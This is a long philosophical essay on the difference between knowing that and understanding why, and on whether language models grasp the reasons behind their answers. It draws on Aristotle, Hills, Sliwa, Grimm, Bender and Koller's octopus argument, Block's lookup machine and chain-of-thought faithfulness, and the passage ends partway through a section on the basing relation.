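# Do language models understand the reasons behind claims, or only reproduce them?

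## What is the difference between knowing that something is true and knowing why?

Philosophers distinguish between knowing that a claim is true and understanding why it is true. A person can know from a tide table that high tide will be at noon without understanding why. Someone who understands why can also explain the Moon's role, and could work out that a nearer Moon would raise higher tides. The distinction comes mainly from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, but mathematics teachers have their own version.

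The distinction now also applies to language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then, usually, to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Language models answer a wide range of questions correctly and can give an explanation for nearly every answer. A good explanation from a person is normally a sign of understanding, because people find it hard to explain something well without understanding it. A good explanation from a language model is weaker evidence, because developers train the model on more written explanations than anyone could read in many lifetimes. The model may understand the reasons, or it may be reproducing other people's explanations of them.

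"Understanding" has other senses that are easy to confuse with this one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes understanding why something is so from understanding a whole subject, such as politics, and from understanding the words of a language. A system could do well on one and badly on another. "Knowing why" is also ambiguous. In ordinary English it can mean anything from having heard the explanation to having mastered it, so "understanding why" is the safer term for mastery.

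### An eclipse, a house fire and a rule for fractions

Aristotle illustrated the difference with a lunar eclipse. Someone can know that the Moon has gone dark without knowing that the Earth is blocking the Sun's light. Aristotle reserved the word *episteme* for grasping the cause as well as the fact. Translators have usually rendered it as "knowledge", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports that several scholars now think "understanding" comes closer. Grimm returns to the eclipse in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* and asks what a person gains in going from the fact to the reason. The traditional answer is that she gains more knowledge, namely knowledge of the cause.

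Duncan Pritchard, a contemporary epistemologist, invented a case to show that this answer is too simple. In Grimm's retelling, a family comes home to find their house burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and the chief says that faulty wiring caused it. The boy believes him, and since the chief is a reliable source who spoke plainly, the boy seems to know that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. Yet he has, in Pritchard's words, "no conception of how faulty wiring might cause a fire". He could not say whether a fuse would have helped, or whether the neighbours, who used the same electrician, ought to worry. The case is useful for thinking about machines because the boy can repeat the explanation word for word to his friends' parents, who may then understand the fire better than he does.

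The third example is a procedure. To divide by a fraction, children learn to turn it upside down and multiply. Penn State World Campus' *Relational and Instrumental Understanding* somewhat critically quotes a classroom rhyme, "Ours is not to reason why, just invert and multiply". Suppose a jug holds 3/4 of a litre and a glass holds 2/5 of a litre. How many glasses will the jug fill?

3/4 ÷ 2/5 = 3/4 × 5/2 = 15/8, or one glass and seven eighths of another.

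A child can divide fractions correctly every time by turning the second one over and multiplying, with no idea why this works. The reason is easier to see with a jug that holds 3/4 of a litre and glasses that hold 2/5 of a litre each. A full litre would fill five glasses of 1/5 of a litre. These glasses are twice that size, so a litre fills half as many, which is 5/2. The upside-down fraction is therefore the number of glasses in one litre. The jug holds only three quarters of a litre, so it fills three quarters of that number, or 3/4 × 5/2.

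The definition of division gives the same result for any fractions. Dividing a/b by c/d means finding the number x such that x × c/d = a/b. Multiplying both sides by d/c leaves x alone on the left, because c/d × d/c is 1, so x = a/b × d/c.

Skemp (1976), in *Relational and Instrumental Understanding*, gave mathematics teachers two terms for this distinction, which he took from Stieg Mellin-Olsen of Bergen University. Relational understanding is "knowing both what to do and why", while instrumental understanding is having "rules without reasons". Skemp admitted he had been reluctant to count the instrumental kind as understanding at all. According to Mitchell (2004), in *When is three quarters three quarters*, Skemp illustrated it with the fraction rule, which leads children to correct solutions but leaves them with little idea of what they have done.

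### What "the reason" can mean

"The reason" for a claim can mean several things. Grimm mentions a boy who has a severe allergic reaction after eating peanuts. In an expanded version of this example, the boy is in a restaurant and someone claims that he is having an allergic reaction. The peanuts are the *explanatory reason*, because they make the claim true. The boy's hives and laboured breathing are *evidence*, which supports believing the claim but did not cause the reaction. A speaker's *basis* for the claim is whatever actually led that speaker to make it.

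When a competent doctor gives a diagnosis, all of these occur together. She sees the hives, learns about the peanuts, and bases her diagnosis on both. Other people in the room are in a weaker position to make that diagnosis.

The cook knows that the sauce contained peanuts and that the boy ate it. She does not know about his allergy and cannot see him from the kitchen. She therefore knows the fact that explains his reaction, but it gives her no evidence that he is having one, and it has not led her to say anything.

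The waiter can see the hives and hear the wheezing, which is good evidence of an allergic reaction, but he has not heard about the peanuts. He announces an allergic reaction only because the manager has told the staff to blame allergies whenever a customer falls ill, so he would have said the same whatever the symptoms were.

The boy's little sister, at the far end of the room with her back turned, shouts "Allergy!" because she learned the word that week and likes it. She is right, but she has a basis for it only in the sense that something led her to say it.

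Philosophers distinguish the reason a claim is true from a person's reason for believing it. In *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, a paper on the logic of understanding, Wei (2026) points out that someone who asks why you know that the Earth orbits the Sun normally wants your evidence. An account of gravity would instead explain why the Earth orbits the Sun. In *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, Morita (2024) describes a student, Alice, who reads in a chemistry textbook that ammonia is polar (one side of the molecule carries more negative charge than the other) because the molecule is shaped like a pyramid. Alice believes this because her teacher recommended the book and it had good reviews, neither of which makes ammonia polar.

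Of the three, the basis is the hardest for an outsider to find out. If someone asked the waiter to justify what he said, he would point to the hives, which would be a good justification but would have nothing to do with why he said it.

### What a person who understands can do

Alison Hills, who writes on knowledge and ethics, has given the most detailed account of what the boy in the house-fire case is missing. She holds that to understand why something is so, a person must believe the right explanation and have six abilities, which she collectively calls cognitive control. Morita quotes them in full. The fraction rule illustrates each of them. Dividing by 2/5 gives the same result as multiplying by 5/2 because one whole contains 5/2 portions of size 2/5.

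1. *Following an explanation that someone else gives.* A teacher goes through the jug and the glasses, and the pupil can tell where each number came from and would notice if the teacher skipped the step about the glass being twice as big.
2. *Explaining it in one's own words.* The pupil makes up an explanation with ribbon, or with laps of a track.
3. *Drawing the conclusion from the reason.* Told only that a whole contains two and a half portions of size 2/5, the pupil concludes that dividing by 2/5 must come to the same as multiplying by 5/2. Nobody has mentioned turning anything upside down.
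4. *Drawing a similar conclusion from a similar reason.* The portion is now 2 1/2 litres, and one litre fills only 2/5 of it. The pupil concludes that dividing by 2 1/2 means multiplying by 2/5. A child who has only the rhyme may well turn over the 1/2, leave the 2 where it is, and multiply by 4.
5. *Finding the reason, given the fact.* Asked why dividing by 2/5 makes a number two and a half times bigger, the pupil answers that this is how many portions go into one.
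6. *Finding the reason for a similar fact.* Asked why dividing by 1/100 multiplies a number by a hundred, the pupil answers that there are a hundred hundredths in a whole.

Some of these abilities are better tests than others. A pupil with a strong memory can fake the second by learning someone else's explanation and changing a few nouns. The fourth and the sixth are harder to fake because they involve cases the pupil has not met, and Hills's account depends mostly on them. Hills also requires success only "in the right sort of circumstances", so a single answer, right or wrong, does not settle whether a pupil understands fractions. A tired pupil who understands them can still get a sum wrong.

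Hills's list does not specify how similar the similar cases must be, and probably cannot, since understanding comes in degrees. In Grimm's example, most people who chop onions understand why their eyes are watering, because they know the cause is the onion and not the time of day or the colour of their shirt. A chemist who knows which sulphur compounds the knife releases can also predict that another vegetable with the same compounds would have the same effect. Wei observes that the standard for understanding also depends on the setting. In a classroom, a child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round may count as understanding why it does, but the same answer may not be enough in an astrophysics seminar.

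Even with this tolerance, the explanation must be true. In an example from Pritchard, repeated in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone thinks an arsonist burned the house down when the wiring caused the fire. That person does not understand why the house burned down, however coherent the arson story is.

### More knowledge, or a further ability?

Everyone in this debate agrees that the boy lacks something the fire chief has, but they disagree about what it is. On one view, he lacks ordinary knowledge that something is the case. Sullivan (2017), in *Understanding*, describes this view as the claim that understanding why something happened is just knowing that it happened because of such-and-such. Philosophers call this reductionism, since it reduces understanding to knowledge. Opponents of reductionism think a person could have all that knowledge and still be unable to use it.

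Paulina Sliwa's *Understanding and Knowing* (2014) makes the best case for reducing understanding to knowledge. Opponents argue that the boy and his father have the same knowledge about why the house burned down, because both know that faulty wiring caused the fire. Since only the father understands why it burned down, they conclude that understanding must be something other than knowledge. Sliwa replies that sharing this one piece of knowledge doesn't mean they have the same knowledge about the fire. Before the chief spoke, the father already knew that frayed insulation can throw sparks and that people forget candles or burn their houses down for the insurance. When he hears "faulty wiring", he can rule out all the other causes and go on to wonder which cable it was. The boy hears the same words but rules out much less, and for all he knows, the television may have exploded. So the father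 understands better because he knows more.

Sliwa then supposes that the boy has no idea what faulty wiring is. In that case he doesn't understand why the fire happened, but it is also no longer plausible that he knows the wiring caused it. He knows only that something adults call "faulty wiring" caused it, which is knowledge about a phrase. The clearer it is that he lacks understanding, the more doubtful it is that he has the knowledge. Sliwa also points out that it sounds like a contradiction to say that a surgeon understands why a drug works but does not know why it works.

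Two other philosophers reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They accept that understanding involves abilities but deny that these abilities are special. Sullivan argues that plain knowledge also takes ability. For example, a driver knows that a traffic light is red only if they would have noticed had it been green. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial" because scientists use them whenever they test one explanation against another.

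The case for a further ability is strongest with Alice and her textbook, because Sliwa's second move does not work on her. She is not just repeating a phrase, as a small child might. Morita allows that she knows that ammonia is polar because of its shape, and that she used real skill in picking a trustworthy book. But if she is told that a water molecule is bent and asked whether water is polar, she may have no idea. Her skill lets her get from facts about the book to the claims printed in it, but not from a molecule's shape to its polarity. According to Morita, Sullivan has confused the abilities a person needs in order to come to know something with the abilities a person acquires in coming to understand it.

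A reductionist can reply that Alice is missing some further facts, namely that each bond in the molecule pulls charge towards one end and that in a pyramid the pulls do not cancel out. But even if the textbook included those facts, Alice would still have to be able to apply them to water. If she couldn't, another sentence about how to apply them would not obviously help, because she would have to apply that one as well. Lewis Carroll wrote a comic dialogue about this problem, in which a tortoise agrees to every premise of an argument, asks Achilles to write down each further rule of inference as another premise, and never gets to the conclusion. Agreeing to statements is different from seeing what follows from them, and Grimm credits Paul Boghossian with recognizing that the dialogue bears on what it is to grasp something.

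Hills's second argument is about luck. A school hands out history books full of errors, and by chance one pupil gets the only accurate copy. She learns from it that Stalin was responsible for the deaths of millions and concludes that he was evil. Hills thinks the pupil is too lucky to *know* why he was evil, but still understands why. Sliwa replies that people often know things through this kind of luck. A detective who spots the decisive clue only because a spider ran across it still knows who the murderer is. Sliwa's reply seems right, and it leaves the argument from luck much weaker than the argument from ability. But Palmira responds to Sliwa in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding* that knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

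Grimm proposes a compromise that keeps the traditional formula, that understanding is knowledge of causes, but changes the object of that knowledge. The boy who merely agrees with the fire chief has accepted a statement, while a boy who understands grasps how what happened to the house depended on the wiring, and can see how a change in the wiring would have changed the outcome. He can answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?", and someone who understands more can answer more of them. Like Sliwa, Grimm doubts that anyone can believe one thing happened because of another without some grasp of this kind, since a boy with none would be closer to parroting the claim than to believing it.

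This brings the two sides fairly close together. If knowing that the wiring caused the fire includes being able to say what would have happened otherwise, then reductionists have made that ability part of the knowledge. If it doesn't, they have to explain what Alice lacks without falling into Carroll's regress.

### What each account would ask of a machine

The computer Watson beat two human champions on a television quiz show in 2011. Big Questions Online's *What Is the Difference Between Knowledge and Understanding?* uses Watson as its example of knowing without understanding, on the ground that it "has no grasp of what makes its answers correct". The accounts above differ on what would have to change for Watson to understand why its answers are correct.

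For a reductionist such as Sliwa, the main issue is how much the system knows about the matter. A language model has an enormous stock of information, but Sliwa distinguishes knowing about fires from knowing about phrases, and the model may only know about phrases. It might have learned that people accept the sentence "the house burned down because of faulty wiring" without learning anything about houses. Whether a machine that has only ever received text can learn more than that is a separate question. Sliwa's view also requires the machine to have knowledge and so, on most accounts of knowledge, some state that counts as belief.

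The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later development of Grimm's view, in which a person who understands something has something like a map of what depends on what, and can change one value on the map and work out the effects. To understand in this sense, a machine would need an internal structure that works the same way.

On Hills's account, a machine that has all six abilities over a decent range of cases meets the conditions on ability, wherever those abilities came from. Morita makes the general point that we judge whether someone knows something by how they came to believe it, and whether they understand it by what they can now do. Hills also requires belief, so a sceptic who thinks that machines have no beliefs can still deny that they understand.

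The philosopher of science Henk de Regt, who also connects understanding with what people can do, argues that a person can understand something without feeling that they do, or have the feeling without the understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people commonly think they understand how a helicopter stays up when they do not. So we can't conclude that a machine fails to understand because it lacks an "aha" feeling, or that it understands because a reader finds its explanation satisfying.

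All the accounts recommend asking what would have happened otherwise, but some of these questions are too easy. Xingming Hu, whom Morita discusses, imagines a child who says that her toy car is moving because she pushed it, but who can't say what would have happened if she hadn't. Hu argues that she does not know that the push caused the movement. Morita agrees, but replies that the question tests only whether the child has the concept of a cause. Anyone who is told that a fire started because of faulty wiring, and who knows what "because" means, can work out that there would have been no such fire without the wiring fault, even if they know nothing about electricity. Testing a machine therefore requires questions that can't be answered from the meaning of "because" alone, such as whether a fuse or battery-powered lamps would have prevented the fire.

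The accounts disagree about a system that has stored the answer to every variation on a case that anyone thinks to ask about, and works none of them out. Such a system would pass any test made up of those variations. Amber Riaz, a reductionist whom Sullivan quotes, suggests that someone who fully understands has a sort of "hyper-knowledge", which covers the reason in this case, the reasons in many slightly different cases, and why the differences matter. That description seems to fit the system, at least if what it has stored counts as knowledge. Hills would say that the system lacks the third and fourth abilities, because it never draws the conclusion *from* the reason. No human memory is big enough to make this a concern with people, but it is a serious possibility with a language model, and only questions that the model's training text did not already answer can rule it out.

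### How a language model is trained

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model is a neural network with billions of parameters or more. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. To write an answer, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

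The parameters start out random. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the network receives a huge amount of text from books, websites and computer code, and at each point it produces probabilities for the next token. The penalty for each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. Suppose the text runs "The house burned down because of faulty" and the next word is "wiring". If the network gave "wiring" a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3; if it gave 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. An automatic procedure then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. After trillions of tokens, the predictions are very good.

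The penalty depends only on the prediction. A network that has stored the phrase "faulty wiring" and a network with some internal model of how electrical faults start fires will get the same score on that sentence. They may get different scores on a sentence that nobody has written before, so pretraining does favor general methods to some extent. We can't tell from the scoring rule how far any given model has developed such methods.

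Developers turn the network into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from people who compare answers, from another model that imitates those people, or, in mathematics and programming, from a program that checks whether the result is correct. A human judge rewards an explanation that looks right, and a checking program usually rewards a correct final answer however the model arrived at it. Neither directly checks the model's basis for what it wrote.

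Many current models write out their reasoning before they give a final answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. Asked about the jug and the glasses, a model might first write that a litre fills two and a half glasses, then that three quarters of two and a half is 15/8, and only then give its answer. These written steps can help produce the answer, because every token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next one, so later steps can use an intermediate result. But the model may also have reached 15/8 some other way, without using the written steps. Researchers use the word *faithfulness* for how closely the reasoning a model states reflects what produced its answer. A chain of thought can be mathematically flawless and still be unfaithful, just as the hives were excellent evidence but had no influence on the waiter.

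## Could a system trained on text come to understand why?

Some critics think we can answer this question without testing any model. They argue that a system trained on text could not have learned the reasons behind what it says, however good its answers are. Their arguments are based on the meaning of words, an imaginary machine that looks up all its answers, and how little understanding people get from being told things.

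### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In *Climbing towards NLU*, a paper on natural language understanding, Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and in time learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

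While A only wants to chat, the octopus does well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what ropes and coconuts are, so it replies with something B often said, "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them, but the octopus can't give a useful answer.

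The octopus stands for a language model, and the argument behind the story goes like this:

1. A language model learns only from *form*, which means the marks, sounds or bytes that language consists of.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, namely what speakers intend to communicate, which is usually about the world.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to learn that relation.
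4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

This argument is about the meaning of words. It applies to reasons only if we also assume that nobody can understand why a house burned down without knowing what "wiring" and "fire" mean. That seems right, and it is close to Sliwa's point that the boy who has never heard of wiring has only learned something about a phrase.

The claim that models learn only from form fitted the models of 2020 better than it fits current ones. Many models now also take in images and sound, and Bender and Koller say their argument does not cover systems with that kind of extra input. They also argue that a model that had read all the Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, could not run a program, because it would never have seen what any program does. But they concede that shared code includes unit tests, which specify what output a piece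 of code should give for a certain input, and that a learner equipped to interpret these would have a partial link to what the code means. A model that writes programs and gets a reward when they pass their tests has a stronger link. Still, most of what models know about fires and coconuts probably comes from text, so the argument's other premises matter.

*Must meaning involve something outside language?* *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) accepts Bender and Koller's proof under some mainstream definitions of meaning, but not all. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend a different definition. Their best example is a postage stamp. You would recognize a stamp made of clear glass, or a scent that intelligent ants used as a stamp, although you had never considered such things when you learned the word. So the objects a word refers to can't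 fix its meaning. A stamp is roughly whatever you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered, and someone who knows how "stamp" connects with "pay", "letter" and "deliver" has much of the concept. Philosophers call these connections a concept's *conceptual role*. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference to objects as one optional part of that role.

This is more convincing for stamps, which we define by what they are for, than for coconuts. Piantadosi and Hill admit that the octopus lacks part of the concept, such as what a coconut looks like. But for understanding why, the connections between concepts seem to matter most. On Grimm's account, understanding mostly requires grasping what depends on what. Suppose the octopus has worked out from the messages that a heavier load does not fly as far, and that a coconut is heavier than a mango. It could then explain why the coconut fell short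 and suggest trying a mango, although it could not recognize either fruit on a beach. That limitation does not arise with fractions, which are not physical objects.

Another reply holds that a model needs very little for its words to refer to things. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a speaker who knows hardly anything about Aristotle can still refer to him, because the name was passed from person to person in a chain that goes back to Aristotle himself. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, uses a Kripkean argument to defend the view that a model's words can refer too. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* rejects both this reply and the one from conceptual role, arguing that models cannot plausibly have the right kinds of intentions, though it allows that readers can gain knowledge from what models write. Settling this dispute wouldn't tell us much about understanding why. The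 boy in the house-fire case can refer to faulty wiring without understanding the fire. Someone who does understand why a fire started also need not intend to communicate anything about it.

*Does text contain enough information?* Bender and Koller made a testable prediction that no pure language model could learn to add. They asked GPT-2, a model from 2019, to complete the sentence "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They also asked GPT-2 about the bear, and one of its suggestions was to place the sticks over your head so that your heart would stop. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, points out that language models have since learned to add, and current models also give sensible advice about bears.

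Guerzhoy thinks the mistake was to overlook how much one can learn by preferring simple theories. Astronomers had only records of lights moving across the sky. Any number of theories fit those records, and astronomers made progress partly by looking for the simplest one. The octopus could do the same with its messages, though more slowly than someone who can run experiments.

Both sides describe text as a projection, like a shadow, of what people think and mean. Bender and Koller call it hopeless to reconstruct the original from the projection. Piantadosi and Hill reply that physicists have sometimes reconstructed the shape of a system with many dimensions from a record of one dimension over time. Similarly, you can learn much more about a chair's shape from a film of its shadow as the chair turns than from a single shadow. Nobody can say in advance how much a learner could recover from all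 written English, so experiments are needed to find out.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick. They gave a text-trained model sixty colour names with their RGB codes, which are sets of three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. All sixty came from one part of the spectrum, and the model then had to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers shuffled the codes at random. They also changed all the codes in a systematic way that made every code wrong but preserved the colours' distances and directions from one another. The model scored 36%, so it was not relying on codes it had memorized. It had apparently learned from text how colours relate to each other, and needed only sixty examples to connect those relations to something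 new. The scores are modest, partly because "wine" counted as wrong if the answer was "dark red", and RGB codes are themselves only symbols. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) goes further and concludes from a range of evidence that genuine grounding does not require sensory experience. That conclusion is hard to accept for the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, which learns language only from intercepted messages and still can't pick out a coconut.

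Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report the common view that a system trained on correlations may be unable to obtain causal knowledge. Fire engines and burning houses appear together in many sentences, and that pattern alone doesn't show which causes the other. But people also write down what happened when they changed something. If an electrician reports that the fuse stopped blowing after she replaced a cable, a reader can learn from her experiment without repeating it. Keller and Eisenmann themselves reject the inference that a simple training goal must lead to simple processing. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, and it has produced animals that defend territories and form friendships.

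### A machine that looks up every answer

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, asks us to imagine all the conversations that people could type in an hour. There are finitely many, because people can type only so many letters in that time. A large team picks out every conversation in which one speaker always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would, and stores them in a machine. When you type a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with it and types the next line. When you reply, it finds one that starts with those three lines, and so on.

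The machine could talk sensibly for an hour about anything, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every clever thing it says. Block compares it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by using each one's moves against the other. He concludes that intelligence depends partly on what goes on inside a system, so good answers can't be enough. If that is true of intelligence, it is surely true of understanding why. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, accepts that the machine is unintelligent but argues that its linguistic behavior shows this, rather than its internal processes.

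An argument against language models must also assume that they work like Block's machine. Yetman quotes several writers who seem to think they do, including some who describe models as stitching together pieces of text from their training data. We can show by counting that this is false for at least some tasks.

Take sums of two 20-digit numbers. The 20-digit numbers run from 10^19 to 10^20 − 1, so there are 9 × 10^19 of them. If a + b and b + a count as the same sum, the number of different sums is about

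(9 × 10^19)² / 2 ≈ 4 × 10^39.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can store. They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model could predict them only by memorizing them. Models of the GPT type held about 3.6 bits per parameter. The models in these tests were much smaller than today's, but suppose the figure also holds for a model with a trillion parameters. It could then store 3.6 × 10^12 bits. The answer to one of these sums takes about 67 bits, but even at one bit per answer, storing the whole list would take

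4 × 10^39 / (3.6 × 10^12) ≈ 10^27

models of that size. The training text could not have contained the list either. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Google trained its model PaLM 2 on 3.6 trillion tokens. If every one of those tokens had somehow been a complete sum, the model would have seen fewer than one in 10^27 of the possible sums. So a model that gets randomly chosen 20-digit sums right must be using some kind of method.

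Choi (2026) makes the same point in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* about John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Someone could ask the man to add any two numbers, so a finite rulebook has to contain a method for adding.

Block would not see this as a problem. He discusses an estimate that the machine would need 10^1500 recorded conversations, and answers that it only has to be logically possible. He adds that anyone who excludes it for using too much storage is already setting a condition on what happens inside, which was his point. Bender and Koller's argument, however, does depend on the size of the list. They say that to keep giving sensible replies without learning meaning, the octopus "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs", and they expect it to fail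 because it can't memorize that many. If a system can't memorize the pairs but still succeeds, the same reasoning suggests that it has learned something more general.

Yetman describes a case outside arithmetic. Researchers trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on written records of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules. They then trained it again with a quarter of the game's possible lines of play removed from the data. When they tested it on games that included the missing lines, which it could hardly have memorized, 99.98% of its moves were legal.

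However, using a method can take as little understanding as memorizing a list. The school method for adding two long numbers works column by column from right to left. Each step takes one digit from each number and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases. A table with 200 entries, plus the instruction to move one column to the left, covers all 4 × 10^39 sums. A child can follow the method perfectly without knowing why she carries the one, which Skemp would call having a rule without a reason. If she knew that she carries because ten ones make a ten, she could also work out that she should carry at sixty when adding minutes.

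Choi says that a system *knows* a subject if it can give an unlimited number of independent answers while its own description stays the same length. The column method passes that test, but so does "just invert and multiply." The test is a reasonable way to separate rules from lists, but it does not separate someone who understands a rule from someone who has only learned it.

Some compact methods soon give wrong answers. Yetman considers a translation program that compares words by their pairs of letters and has stored *chaton* as the French for "kitten". The program seems to generalize when it is given the new word "kitty" and correctly answers *chaton*, because "kitty" shares the pairs *ki*, *it* and *tt* with "kitten". But "kitchen" shares *ki*, *it* and *en* with "kitten", so the program would presumably translate that as *chaton* too. Yetman argues that a program like this uses representations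 of its input, and deliberately leaves open whether representations amount to understanding. Block also foresaw that a real machine might combine a fairly small store of conversations with "a bag of tricks".

The counting argument is also weak evidence about the questions people ask most. Thousands of web pages explain why the sky is blue, and a model has plenty of room to store that explanation. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorize it until they run out of capacity and only then begin to rely on general patterns. A large model may well recite the explanation of the blue sky and still work out the sum.

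### Can anyone be told why?

You can learn that the next train leaves at 4:15 just by being told. Understanding does not seem to pass between people so easily. A teacher can explain type 2 diabetes clearly to a class, and some of the students will still not see how it works. The philosopher Myles Burnyeat, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that "understanding is not transmissible in the same sense as knowledge is". According to Hills, this is because understanding is an ability, and abilities are hard to pass on. You can't make someone a pianist by describing how to play. The epistemologist Linda Zagzebski thinks that each person has to do the "seeing" involved in understanding for themselves.

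This seems to be a problem for language models, which learn mostly from what people have written. If writing is testimony, and testimony passes on knowledge without understanding, then a model might learn many facts about causes and still lack understanding, like the boy after the fire.

Several philosophers have replied that people pass on understanding all the time. In an example of Grimm's, you ask a friend why he is late, he says "traffic", and you understand. According to Kenneth Boyd, this works when the listener already has the right conceptual scaffolding. You already know that traffic slows a journey, so one word is enough. Boyd also answers Zagzebski's point by noting that nobody can believe something for you either, yet people pass on knowledge by telling each other things. Xingming Hu argues that someone who knows the cause of an event already understands it to a low degree, so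 testimony can transmit at least that much.

The traffic example shows that being told why can complete someone's understanding, but not that it can start it. The father and the boy heard the same words from the fire chief, but only the father had the background knowledge needed to understand the explanation. A model trained purely on text would have to get that background from more text, which raises again the question of how much a learner can recover from text alone.

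Even if Burnyeat and Hills are right, a reader may still come to understand. Burnyeat says that expressing understanding does not normally produce it in the listener. Yet students learn chemistry from books, partly by doing the exercises. A model's training text also contains exercises, along with worked solutions, corrections of mistakes, and long arguments about why something failed. In pretraining, the model has to predict how each solution continues, much as a pupil might cover up the next line and try to work it out. Reinforcement learning with a checking program is even less like testimony, because the model makes its own attempts and learns only which ones succeeded.

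Practice makes understanding possible without guaranteeing it. Plenty of children have done every exercise in the chapter on fractions with nothing but the rhyme. What this reply does show is that "it learned from what people wrote" is not a reason to stop looking. (In ethics, where philosophers have argued most about testimony, there are further reasons to be uneasy about taking someone's word.)

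### Does it matter where the grasp came from?

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, gives a different reason to suspect that models have only borrowed information. Hila reserves the term *reflective knowledge* for true beliefs that a person can back up with well-grounded reasons. Hila argues that models lack this knowledge and instead "reliably transmit information whose reflective basis has been established in advance". On this view, scientists did the experiments and checked the results, and the model passes on their conclusions.

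Hila's claim that models lack access to the grounds for what they say is mainly about evidence rather than explanatory reasons. A retired sailor might forget every observation and book that convinced her that the Moon causes the tides, but still be able to explain how it does so and work out what a nearer Moon would do. She would have lost most of her evidence but would still understand why there are tides. Alice, by contrast, has decent grounds for what she believes about ammonia, because her chemistry textbook is well reviewed, but she doesn't understand it. So even if Hila is right, models might understand some of what they say. Whether the grounds a model cites play any part in producing its answer is a separate question.

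The epistemologist Jonathan Kvanvig goes furthest in separating understanding from how it was acquired. He imagines a dyslexic reader with an error-filled history book about how the Comanche dominated the Southern Plains in the nineteenth century. By a miracle, the reader's dyslexia turns every error into a truth. Kvanvig thinks this reader can come to understand the subject, because the reader's picture is accurate, fits the evidence the reader has, and connects the pieces properly. If he is right, it doesn't matter that a model got its picture by predicting tokens.

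Most people will find this hard to accept, and Grimm, Pritchard and Khalifa have objected to it. Pritchard says that a person has to acquire understanding "in the right kind of way", through a reliable source or method. But he and Hills allow for some luck, such as that of a pupil who happens to get the only accurate history book.

A language model is in a better position than Kvanvig's reader. Its training text contains many errors, but knowledgeable people wrote a lot of it, and in mathematics and programming, programs can check the model's answers and reward correct ones. So even if Pritchard is right, a model could meet his requirement in subjects where its training is reliable enough. That reliability will vary by subject, and researchers can measure a model's accuracy on each.

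### What the arguments leave to experiment

Block showed that good answers alone don't prove understanding. A system that has only read text will also lack something people have, at least the ability to recognize a coconut. But it might still understand why a fraction rule works or why a fuse prevents fires.

Researchers still have to find out which methods models have learned. Keller and Eisenmann mention a framework by Chen, Grimm and two colleagues (2026) that separates accounts of machine understanding based on what a machine can do from accounts based on its internal models of the world. A machine could satisfy one kind of account and fail the other, so researchers need to test behavior on unfamiliar problems and also examine the internal workings. For example, a model that correctly carries at sixty when it adds minutes may have worked this out from the reason for carrying, or it may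 have a separate rule for clocks, and its answer would be the same either way.

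## Is a model's answer based on the reasons it gives?

A language model that gives a right answer and a good explanation may not have based the answer on what the explanation contains. Similarly, the waiter in the restaurant announced an allergic reaction because of his manager's instructions, not because of the boy's hives. Philosophers call the link that was missing between the hives and his announcement the *basing relation*.

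### Having a reason and believing because of it

A juror hears evidence that favors the defendant. He understands it and could repeat it, but he believes the defendant is innocent only because of his horoscope. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but he does not hold it for those reasons. Many philosophers would say that the evidence justifies the verdict but that the juror is not justified in believing it.

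They disagree about what the link consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes causal theories, which hold that a reason is the basis of a belief only if it causes the belief in an appropriate way. The phrase "in an appropriate way" excludes odd cases. Suppose the testimony was so dull that the juror took out a newspaper and formed his belief by reading his horoscope. The testimony helped to cause his belief, but he did not base his belief on the testimony.

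Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, lists three alternatives. One depends on whether the reason seems good to the believer. Another depends, roughly, on whether the believer would tend to give up the belief on losing the reason. The last depends on what the believer would say if asked to defend the belief.

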